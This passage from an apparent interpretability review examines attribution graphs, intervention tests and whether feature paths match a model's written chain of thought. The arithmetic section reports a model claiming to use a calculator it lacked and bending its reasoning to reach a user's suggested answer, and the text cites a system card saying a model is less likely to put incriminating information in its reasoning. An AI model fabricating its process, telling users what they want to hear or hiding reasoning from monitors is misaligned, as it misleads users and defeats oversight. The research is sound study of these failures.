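This bias only hides steps, so it can't explain why "Texas" appears in the Dallas graph. It might partly explain the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues interpreted that edge as a shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the transcoder could have introduced the shortcut.

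### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their replacement models are incomplete. Without corrections, their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, gave the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a higher reconstruction error than the one for the research model (21.7% compared with 11.5%).

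The 50% figure is still cited, for example in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for another model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but it uses its own prompts, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

Graphs for single prompts avoid this problem by including the error terms described earlier as nodes with no inputs or labels. The copy then matches the original exactly, but only because these error nodes contain whatever the transcoders miss, as Shi and colleagues note. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right.

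*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows this by changing the model while keeping the transcoder fixed. After the researchers edited one fact in a model's weights, the replacement score on prompts about that fact fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score, which gives partial credit for explaining the inputs to important nodes, fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. The error nodes now accounted for the part of the computation that the old transcoder could no longer represent.

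Sometimes error nodes hide everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and spelling, and it refused. The researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes.

Because the graphs take attention patterns as given, they can fail to explain behaviour that older methods could explain. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In simpler models, the reason is that "Aunt" came just before it. A graph also contains only active features by default, so it can miss cases where the important event was one feature suppressing another. These gaps help explain why Lindsey and colleagues got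 satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What constrained patching can test

To test a path, researchers have to change a feature in the original model, which is awkward when the feature writes to many layers. Adding its direction at every layer could count the effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching instead:

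1. They choose an intervention layer.
2. For each layer up to that one, they take the MLP output from the original run and adjust only the part that the chosen feature writes.
3. They hold those MLP outputs fixed and let the model compute the later layers normally. Attention patterns stay as they were.

This makes some results certain in advance. In the earlier three-feature example, "Dallas" had strength 2 and an edge weight of 0.75 to "Texas", whose input was 1.8. Changing "Dallas" to −2 lowers that input by 4 × 0.75 = 3, to −1.2, and "Texas" turns off. If "Texas" reads at or before the intervention layer, this follows arithmetically from subtracting a vector that the "Texas" detector picks up. None of the model's own MLPs has processed the change, so the result would be the same even if the model never used "Dallas" to work out "Texas".

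Effects later in the path are the real test of the graph. If "say Austin" reads after the intervention layer, its activity depends on how the original MLPs respond to the changed input. Their response might not match the graph's prediction, either because mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh the predicted effect or because the indirect path doesn't exist in the original model. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence. By that standard, getting "Sacramento" by swapping in California is much stronger evidence than seeing "Texas" weaken after they inhibited "Dallas".

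Constrained patching also leaves researchers many choices. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features, try several intervention layers and keep the layer with the largest effect. They often need to push features to negative values, or well above their typical strength, before the answer changes. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", reversing the feature for "say a word with A in second place" had little effect, but reversing it at five times its strength did have an effect.

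In their addition example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95, and the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should make it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Both interventions changed only the last digit, as the separate paths would predict, but the graph didn't reliably predict the new digit.

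### Measuring agreement across many features

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests that don't depend on choosing a good example. For 20 prompts, they removed the graph's features one at a time and recorded how much each later feature changed. The Spearman correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72, where 1 means the two rank all the feature pairs in the same order. Influence through several steps predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges did.

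A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the model, but the comparison ignores whether an effect was positive or negative. The interventions also covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so some of the effects on nearby features were largely guaranteed. The correlation could be lower for effects that the model itself had to compute.

Their most demanding test measures mechanistic faithfulness, or how closely the copy and the original respond to the same disturbance. They changed the activations at one position in both models, subtracted the undisturbed run from each, and compared the two differences. One layer later, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, an angle of about 37°. The squared error was about 40% of the size of the actual change.

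Agreement then got much worse from layer to layer. The predicted direction of the change became gradually less accurate, and its predicted size could be very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the copy keeps the model's rescaling fixed. Ordinary transcoders predicted the direction about as well. This is a serious weakness for feature chains, since a chain with several steps usually crosses many layers. The tests support individual links over short distances much better than they support whole paths.

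*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tests links in graphs whose features cover whole turns of a conversation. For each graph's 40 largest edges, the researchers strengthened the source feature and measured the change in the target, for 36,000 interventions in all. The effect had the same sign as the edge almost every time. This is reassuring about strong edges, but it doesn't test whether the graphs miss important edges or whether the links combine into a chain.

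Interventions can confirm a graph's paths only if they are made in the original model. An ablation inside the replacement model will always agree with the graph, because both come from the same equations. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1, cites this as its reason for running ablations in the generator itself.

### Causal Concept Graphs

*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, by Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), reports a Causal Fidelity Score of 5.65 for its graphs, compared with 1.03 for randomly chosen features. The ablations behind this score do not involve running GPT-2 Medium, the original model, so the score is not strong evidence that the model reasons through the paths in the graphs.

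Meherab and colleagues first run GPT-2 on 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets. For each question, they average the activations at layer 12 over all the tokens and use an SAE to describe the average with 13 active features out of 256. They keep the 64 features that are active most often and put their strengths in a table *C*, with one row per question. Then they fit a set of weights *W* so that

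C ≈ CW

The method predicts each feature's strength from a weighted sum of the others. One penalty keeps the number of arrows small, and another prevents loops. The resulting graph has 226 to 260 arrows.

To "ablate" feature *i*, they set its column in *C* to zero and see how much the predictions in *CW* change for the features it points to. For question *n* and target *j*, the prediction is

(CW)ₙⱼ = Cₙ₁W₁ⱼ + Cₙ₂W₂ⱼ + … + Cₙ₆₄W₆₄ⱼ

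Removing feature *i* deletes one term, CₙᵢWᵢⱼ, and leaves all the others alone. Summed over questions and averaged over targets, the effect is therefore

Δᵢ = (average weight of the arrows leaving i) × (total strength of i over all questions)

Suppose a feature has strengths of 2, 1 and 0 on three questions and two outgoing arrows with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Its effect score is the average weight times the total strength, or 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This calculation uses only the table of strengths and the weights, so deleting every layer of GPT-2 after the twelfth would not change the score.

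The score then compares 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones. For each pair, it divides the effect of the first feature by the effect of the random one and caps the ratio at 10. It then averages the ratios across pairs. Random features often have no outgoing arrows, so their effect is zero and the ratio is set to 10. If this happened in half the pairs, the other half would need an average ratio of only 1.3 to give a score of 5.65. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows, but they also infer from the cap that the true score is higher.

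A more basic problem with the arrows is that all 64 features come from layer 12, and features in the same layer can't affect each other within one forward pass. The arrows can only record which features tend to be active on the same questions. They might usefully summarize a dataset, and the graphs do differ between datasets. To learn what GPT-2 does, the researchers would have to remove a feature from its layer 12 activations, run the remaining layers, and measure later features and the answer.

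### Replications on known mechanisms

Researchers can also check circuit tracing against a mechanism already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later ones. Goodfire's replacement model matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time.

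The graph did contain relevant features, and several become active just before a larger number in ordinary text. The details fit the known mechanism less well:

- The highest-ranked feature for the answer "18" favours years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 after 90.
- Another feature contributes only when the starting year is 11, like an entry in a lookup table.
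- A third promotes small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task needs.

Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, and averaging over many might have given clearer results. It also found features that the earlier work had not reported, including one that promotes even numbers after odd ones and is also active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

The Neuronpedia review reports that several groups reproduced many of Anthropic's findings with their own versions of the method, mostly on smaller models and simpler behaviour, but also ran into similar problems. Transcoders can "shatter" a regular structure into many separate features. Other work suggests that models place numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, while attribution graphs show lookup tables for particular combinations of digits. A graph also traces only one calculation, such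 as 57 + 39, so it could be right about every feature active on that prompt and still miss the model's general method for adding two numbers.

### Neurons or transcoder features

One way to avoid an unfaithful copy is to build circuits from the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues, whose neuron circuit for the Dallas question matched Anthropic's groups, evaluate their circuits in the original model. They replace every neuron outside the circuit with its average activity and calculate

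faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) ÷ (full model − nothing)

where each term is the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose a full model prefers "are" to "is" by 4 points after "The parents", the circuit alone does so by 3.6, and the model shows no preference when everything has its average value. The faithfulness is 0.9. They also run the reverse test, which removes the circuit and keeps everything else. A complete circuit should leave no preference behind.

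On a subject-verb agreement task, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored close to perfect on both tests. Keeping 10% of the candidate connections between neurons preserved more than 80% of the behaviour. Neurons need no error nodes, because they are the model's actual parts. But this task is simple, and a set of neurons can pass both tests even if the researcher has put them in the wrong order.

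Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did considerably worse than transcoder features. Arora and colleagues reply that this comparison switched off all weakly active neurons, and that nobody had reported the simpler test of applying the same tracing method to unmodified neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives them some support, reporting that many transcoder features are effectively individual neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, transcoders were also worse than neurons at matching how an MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity.

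These results make neurons a necessary baseline for any claim about transcoder graphs. But Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, and grouping or labelling them brings back some of the judgement that transcoders were meant to reduce.

### Similar features with different effects

Whatever the units, a feature's label may not show what the feature does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that are both active on "green" in the question "What is the color of grass?" The two have similar example texts and promote similar words, but inhibiting one changes the model's answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

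The two features differ in the later features they connect to. The first leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second leads to features for colour codes on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green instead, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, where a score of 0 meant always putting the right one first and guessing would score about 0.5. With example texts alone, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding each feature's later connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355.

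The improvement is modest and ten groups is a small sample, but the result applies directly to feature paths. A feature in a graph can have exactly the right label and still have no effect on the answer. The graph's connections provide some information about causes, but far too little to replace an intervention.

### Testing graphs that disagree

Most intervention tests check whether one graph's predictions are roughly correct. A decisive test would use cases where two graphs of the same answer predict different results. The MIT licence example is a good candidate. If the ordinary transcoders are right, the verb-list features depend on the output of earlier layers, and blocking that input should make "sell" less likely. If the cross-layer graph is right, early features produce "sell" directly, and the block should have little effect. Steering the verb features doesn't show which graph is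 right, because it doesn't measure how much the model ordinarily relies on them.

Researchers should make a numerical prediction from each graph before the experiment, including any predictions of no effect. They would then intervene in the original model, either removing the input or replacing it with its value from another natural prompt, so that nothing reaches an artificial strength. They would measure the effect only on the answer and on features after the intervention layer. Attention should be allowed to change, since fixing it could hide part of the real effect. A random change of the same size would show how easily the answer shifts in general.

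The prompts should be a random sample, and a graph that ends in error nodes should count as a failure. Researchers should also run the whole procedure on models with a known mechanism, such as the two-layer logic network, to find out how often it picks the wrong graph.

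## Do feature paths agree with the written chain of thought?

A written chain of thought is easy to read but may not describe how the model reached its answer. A feature path is closer to the computation, but it is harder to trace and can also be wrong. The two mostly cover different things, which limits how well either can serve as a check on the other. A feature path runs through the layers of one forward pass and ends at a single token, while a written chain contains what the model passed on from one forward pass to later ones.

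### Why writing allows more steps

Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers, so a result in the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. If a task has enough steps that depend on one another, the model therefore has to write some of them down.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable point and the next. They split the network into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the longest path through them. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add both pairs at once and then add the totals. Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

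- The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and a ReLU.
- The second takes 4, because it also has to add four numbers.
- The output takes 3, a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

The total is 9. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, the upper bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂T arithmetic steps per forward pass, where *T* is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, while writing one more token allows another forward pass. Because the bound counts arithmetic steps, it doesn't give the number of reasoning steps that fit into a pass. The bound also depends on what counts as readable. If a latent reasoning model's latent thoughts don't count, its passes form one much longer opaque computation.

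*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that if a written chain of thought raises a transformer's accuracy above the best it could do without the chain's content, no shallow computation could have written that chain, even approximately. Later parts of the chain have to depend on earlier ones, and larger inputs require more of these dependent steps. This is reassuring for people who rely on written reasoning, because some of the serial work on hard enough problems has to pass through the text, but it doesn't guarantee that the words mean what they appear to mean.

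Such proofs are also no guide to where the limit lies in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a theorem that an *L*-layer transformer must fail at applying *L* functions in sequence when

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where *H* is the number of attention heads per layer, *d* is their dimension, *p* is the number of bits per value and *n* is the size of the input. For GPT-2 small at 16 bits, the left side is 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288. With 12 layers, *n* would need more than a quadrillion digits before the theorem applied. Researchers therefore have to measure what models can do.

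### How many hops models manage without writing

A multi-hop question requires using the answer to one part to look up the next, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that must answer immediately has to find 86 internally and then use it.

A model could also get the answer by a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

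*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models without a written chain of thought (CoT). The hops in its questions are mostly unrelated, and always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

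OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, goes further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) asked it which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The question identified the inventor as the person a capital city's airport is named after, and Subramani made it longer by describing the city less directly.

| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
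|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The test was informal and used 24 prompts, but the questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

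The number of layers can't explain most of this progress. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (华尔街见闻 [Wallstreetcn], 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has said the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet GPT-4 mostly failed at two hops. Depth limits what a model can do, but models can apparently fall far short of that limit.

Retrieving facts from memory seems to be a larger obstacle. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that Astra made up to ten hops with perfect accuracy on a lookup task that didn't require recalling facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models can know both facts and still fail to combine them when the second hop falls outside their training distribution. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two invented facts learned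 through fine-tuning, but could succeed when one of them was real.

One possible reason is that a model looks up many facts in its early layers, so an intermediate answer that appears in a middle layer comes too late to be used in those lookups. Running the same layers again would let the model use it. Kahn reports that Astra does this in part of its architecture, and Subramani suggests that the looping helps with hidden multi-hop reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI has tested this by comparing Astra with the same model without the loop.

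Smaller models are much worse at implicit multi-hop reasoning. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, while the training data needed grew exponentially. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), two-hop reasoning only began to emerge in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt mostly removed it. Many of the feature studies in earlier sections used models of about this size or smaller, so their results may be weak evidence of how long a feature path can be in a frontier model.

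*Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that takes two hops per written step could reason twice as deep as one that takes a single hop, with a chain of the same length. If a model took four hops per step, ten written steps could stand for forty hops. A reader would see only ten of them, and feature paths would be most useful for finding the other thirty.

Even meaningless text can improve a model's answers. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that many frontier models improved at arithmetic in the same way. By contrast, rows of dots didn't help the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022. The numbers are fixed in advance, so they can't carry a result back to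 the early layers. They presumably give the model more positions to compute at in parallel, and none of that computation appears in the text.

The hops also may not happen in the order a reader would expect. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) decoded Llama 3's activations at the last word of four-hop questions it answered correctly. On average, the final answer became readable around layer 4, and the result of the first hop only around layer 19. The early answer may come from a shortcut, or the earlier hops may have taken place at other words. Either way, researchers can't assume that the features follow the steps of the question or the steps the model would have written.

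### Three arithmetic problems

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps with its features in three cases. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote 0.8. The attribution graph showed it computing the square root of 64 to get the 8, so the features agreed with the text.

In the second case, the model had to find cos(23423), which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a number. The graph showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out a calculation that doesn't appear in the graph. The model might also have favoured digits that are common in cosines, since the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

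In the third case, the model again needed to multiply cos(23423) by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 combined with features for 5 and "divide by 5" to activate "4 / 5 → 0.8" and then "say 8". The features for 5 drew on both the question and the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". The text runs from the cosine to the final answer, but the model worked backwards from the user's answer. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed this, because the true cosine (in radians) is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

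Lindsey and colleagues tested the third graph by suppressing each group of features. Suppressing any group weakened the groups after it. Suppressing "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made the model less likely to begin with an 8, and suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved its response away from 0.8.

They then varied the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's chain of thought consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square root problem, the model always calculated that the square root of 64 is 8 and ended with the correct answer, although it sometimes expressed doubt along the way.

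Varying the hint is the more convincing test, and it doesn't require any features. It shows that the hint determined the outcome in one problem but not in the other. The graph also shows how the hint did this, through a division by 5 that the model never wrote down. The evidence is weakest for the made-up cosine, because that conclusion depends on something being absent from a graph that is known to be incomplete.

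Lindsey and colleagues call their example "somewhat artificial" and note that they had a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor reading ordinary transcripts would have no such guess. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the hint. Each graph explains only one token, so the conclusion that the first chain was faithful applies only to the "8".

### Patching features between two kinds of prompt

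Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, a paper at the AAAI 2026 conference, tried to measure the effect of written reasoning on features across many problems. They used GSM8K and two old open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. One prompt contained three worked examples followed by the problem, and the other contained only the problem. They took the activation at the last token in layer 2, described it with SAE features, and copied *K* feature strengths from the run with examples into the run without. The measure of success was

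Δ = log P(correct answer after patching) − log P(correct answer before)

In the larger model, patching in the 20 features that differed most between the two runs usually raised this score. With the larger of two feature dictionaries, patching in just two features raised it by more than 3.2. In the smaller model, the effects were erratic and often negative. Patching 20 features in the opposite direction had little effect on the larger model.

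Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in large enough models. The model hadn't written any reasoning when they took the activations, and the two runs differed only in their prompts. The patched features could represent a reasoning step, but they could equally represent that the text contains solved maths problems and that a number should come next.

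Their control makes the result harder to interpret, because randomly chosen features often did better than the top-ranked ones. In one example, random features raised the gain from 1.2 to 4.3. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. The patch may instead have mismatched features. They trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, as did the study of Thinking and NoThinking modes, so feature 5 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 5 in the other. If the patch copied feature strengths between dictionaries by feature number, it inserted arbitrary directions.

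The answer may also remain unlikely despite the gain. An increase of 4.3 in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 74, so an answer that started at one in a million would rise only to about one in 13,500. Chen and colleagues don't report whether patching made the model solve more problems.

Chen and colleagues also report that features were easier to label when the prompt included worked examples. For the larger model, the average label score was 0.056 with examples and −0.013 without, a statistically significant difference. But both scores are close to zero, so the labels hardly predicted the features' activity. They acknowledge that they patched only one token and didn't trace effects through the reasoning, and they suggest tracing them step by step in future work.

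### Shared features and features that matter

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoid two of these problems by using models that write out a chain of thought and a single SAE to describe the two runs they compare. The model answers a question directly in one run and after its written reasoning in the other. The researchers compare the features at the position of the answer, asking how similar the two sets are and whether the answer depends on the features they share.

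A made-up example shows how overlap, cosine similarity and causal effect differ. Suppose features A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1 when the model answers directly. After written reasoning, A is at 2, B is at 4, C is off and a new feature D is at 1. Two of the four features are active in both runs, so the overlap is 0.5. The cosine similarity, which takes strength into account, is 14 / (√14 × √21), or about 0.82. To test whether A and B matter, the researchers ablate both in the direct run. If the probability of the model's answer then falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the causal score Δp is 0.5. If it stays at 0.8, the score is zero, and the cosine similarity doesn't help explain why the model gave its answer.

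Wang and colleagues tested this on five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and on four sets of maths, logic and science questions. Similarity was generally high but only weakly related to the causal score. Among cases with above-median similarity, 54% also had an above-median causal score, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Seeing the same concepts in a model's text and in its activations is therefore poor evidence that those concepts produced the answer.

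Removing the shared features as a group substantially lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. This is a much better control than most studies of reasoning features have. However, removing the strongest features in the direct run had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so the two sets may be largely the same.

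The causal score also varied by layer. It generally peaked in the middle to late layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it differed by up to 0.3 between adjacent layers. A result from one layer, such as Chen and colleagues' from layer 2, could easily have been different at another.

In a case study, Wang and colleagues compared the labels of shared features with what Gemma-2-9B wrote about a passage on Chinese folk art. Early features concerned the topic, and a feature for Chinese-to-English translation appeared at layer 21. Some features matched the written reasoning, but others with a large causal effect had no counterpart in it. Some of what the model wrote also didn't appear among the most active features. The comparison relies on automatic labels, so some mismatches may be labelling errors.

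The method counts a chain as faithful if the answer depends on the same features with and without it. A more basic limit of this test is that it uses only questions where the model gives the same answer both ways. This leaves out questions that the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning, where the answer is most likely to depend on the text. On those questions, a faithful chain could use features that never appear in a direct answer. The researchers also look only at the answer position, so they don't test whether one written step leads to the next.

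### Behavioural tests of the text

Researchers can also test written reasoning without looking inside the model. One common method, which Wang and colleagues describe, is to put a hint in the prompt and count the chain as unfaithful if the model uses the hint without mentioning it. Another is to check how often the answer depends on a particular written step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 frontier models. On GSM8K, steps were necessary 88% of the time for o4-mini and 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the figure was below 18%.

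A written step can accurately describe a model's reasoning even if the model doesn't need to write it to reach the answer. A strong model may not need to write anything to solve a grade-school problem. GPT-6 Astra answered 97% of a similar set of problems correctly without written reasoning, so deleting one of its steps would seldom change the answer, even if the step were accurate.

Omissions are more worrying when the missing information is incriminating. OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These tests can show that the text omits something, even for models whose activations outsiders can't see. But they don't show what the model computed instead, which a feature path might.

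### Check, replace or supplement

A feature path can't replace a written chain for long reasoning. Each path ends at one token, so a chain of a thousand tokens would need a thousand graphs, plus an account of how each token affected the later ones. Every result that returns from a late layer to an early one also has to pass through a written token, whereas information can bypass any set of labelled features through error nodes or directions that the SAE missed. But when a model answers without writing out its reasoning, a feature path may be the only available account of its steps.

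Researchers can use feature paths to check individual written steps, but so far only when they already suspect a particular alternative, as they did with the user's hint. Agreement can be weak evidence, because a model about to write "8" will have features that promote "8" however it got there, so the informative features are further back in the path. When the text and the graph disagree, either could be wrong. For now, feature paths are best used as a supplement, to help researchers choose which experiment to run on a suspicious step.

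A blind trial would show whether attribution graphs help analysts identify unfaithful chains of thought. Researchers would collect several hundred chains and change the prompts to establish whether each answer depended on a hint, the written steps or neither. Some chains should come from ordinary use, and some from problems that the model can't solve without writing. One group of analysts would get only the text, and another would also get the graphs. Neither would know the results of the prompt changes. If the second group identified unfaithful chains no more accurately than the first, the graphs would not be working as a check.

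A second experiment could test whether a feature path is connected to a written chain by applying the swap test proposed for latent thoughts to a written step. The researcher changes an intermediate number in the text and lets the model continue. If the answer changes accordingly, restoring the original values of only the features that read the number should bring back the original answer. If the answer stays the same after the edit, the model is getting the number from somewhere else, and a good graph should have shown that route before the edit.

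## Feature chains in vision and vision-language models

Researchers described chains of features in an image classifier five years before Anthropic published its graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Since then, most work on vision has studied features one at a time, which can show what a feature responds to and sometimes what effect it has, but not whether it activates the next feature in a chain. The evidence on chains comes from that early classifier, from circuit tracing in models that take both images and text, and from models that reason through visual latent thoughts.

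### A car detector built from wheels and windows

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds. They found a neuron in one of its later layers that detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They could read this from the weights because InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid with one weight for each relative position.

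Suppose, with made-up weights, that a window adds 1 in the upper half of the neuron's view and subtracts 1 in the lower half, and a wheel does the reverse. An upright car scores 2, while an upside-down car scores −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The neuron's output therefore depends on where the parts are as well as whether they are present.

A longer chain spans four layers and ends in a detector for dog heads. The network has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Neurons at the end of the chain respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues note that eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later detectors more directly, much as "Dallas" has a direct edge to "say Austin".

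These chains have an advantage over attribution graphs because they come from the network's own weights rather than a replacement model. The evidence is strongest for curve detectors, where the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their theory and got a detector that behaved much like the real one. For cars and dogs, the weights show that one feature can activate another, but not how much the classification of a given photograph depends on that connection. Olah and colleagues left the test of editing the dog circuit's weights to a later article.

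The car example also shows why researchers turned to sparse features. In the layer after the one that detects the car, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so a chain of single neurons becomes hard to follow.

### Rules over visual concepts

Olah and colleagues also mention circuits that compute AND, OR or XOR over visual features. A rule such as "windows above and wheels below → car" describes the network if researchers have read it from the weights.

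A rule learner instead takes a table listing the concepts detected in each image and the image's category, and searches for short rules that predict the category. If the categories are the correct labels and the rules give the final answer, the rules replace the rest of the network. The logic program in ActivationReasoning does this for text, and Helff and colleagues suggest extending it to images.

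If the categories are the network's own answers, the rules summarise its behaviour but may not describe how it works. The network could recognise cars by the road beneath them, while the learner picks wheels because wheels and roads usually appear together. Removing the wheel feature from the network and checking whether it still answers "car" would help show whether the network relies on wheels.

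### Sparse features in vision transformers

A vision transformer has a vector for each image patch and often one more, the class token, that summarises the whole image. Researchers can train an SAE on either. A class-token feature can indicate that a photograph contains a whale, but locating the whale requires patch features.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on the class token at every layer of DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. They wanted to know whether the features match categories in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree. For each feature, they found the smallest category that contains all the image classes the feature is active on, and calculated

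coverage = classes the feature is active on ÷ all image classes in that category

A feature active on three of four kinds of whale would have a coverage of 0.75. Of 491,520 SAE features, only 479, or about one in a thousand, had a coverage above 0.99, compared with six of the same number of random vectors. Some of these SAE features matched categories such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. Useful visual features can also score low on this measure, since one for stripes would be active across many categories.

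To label a patch feature, researchers usually look at the images and patches where it is most active. This can mislead because attention mixes information from across the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, that was most active on a patch of bare floor. They traced its activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature depended on both the pills and a frowning face, and they labelled it "Despair".

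Han and colleagues checked their method by adding patches to a blank image in order of importance. The patches that their method ranked highest restored a feature's activity faster than the patches where the feature had been most active. They also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand and found that the mismatch was rare in early layers but affected about 14% of features at layer 22.

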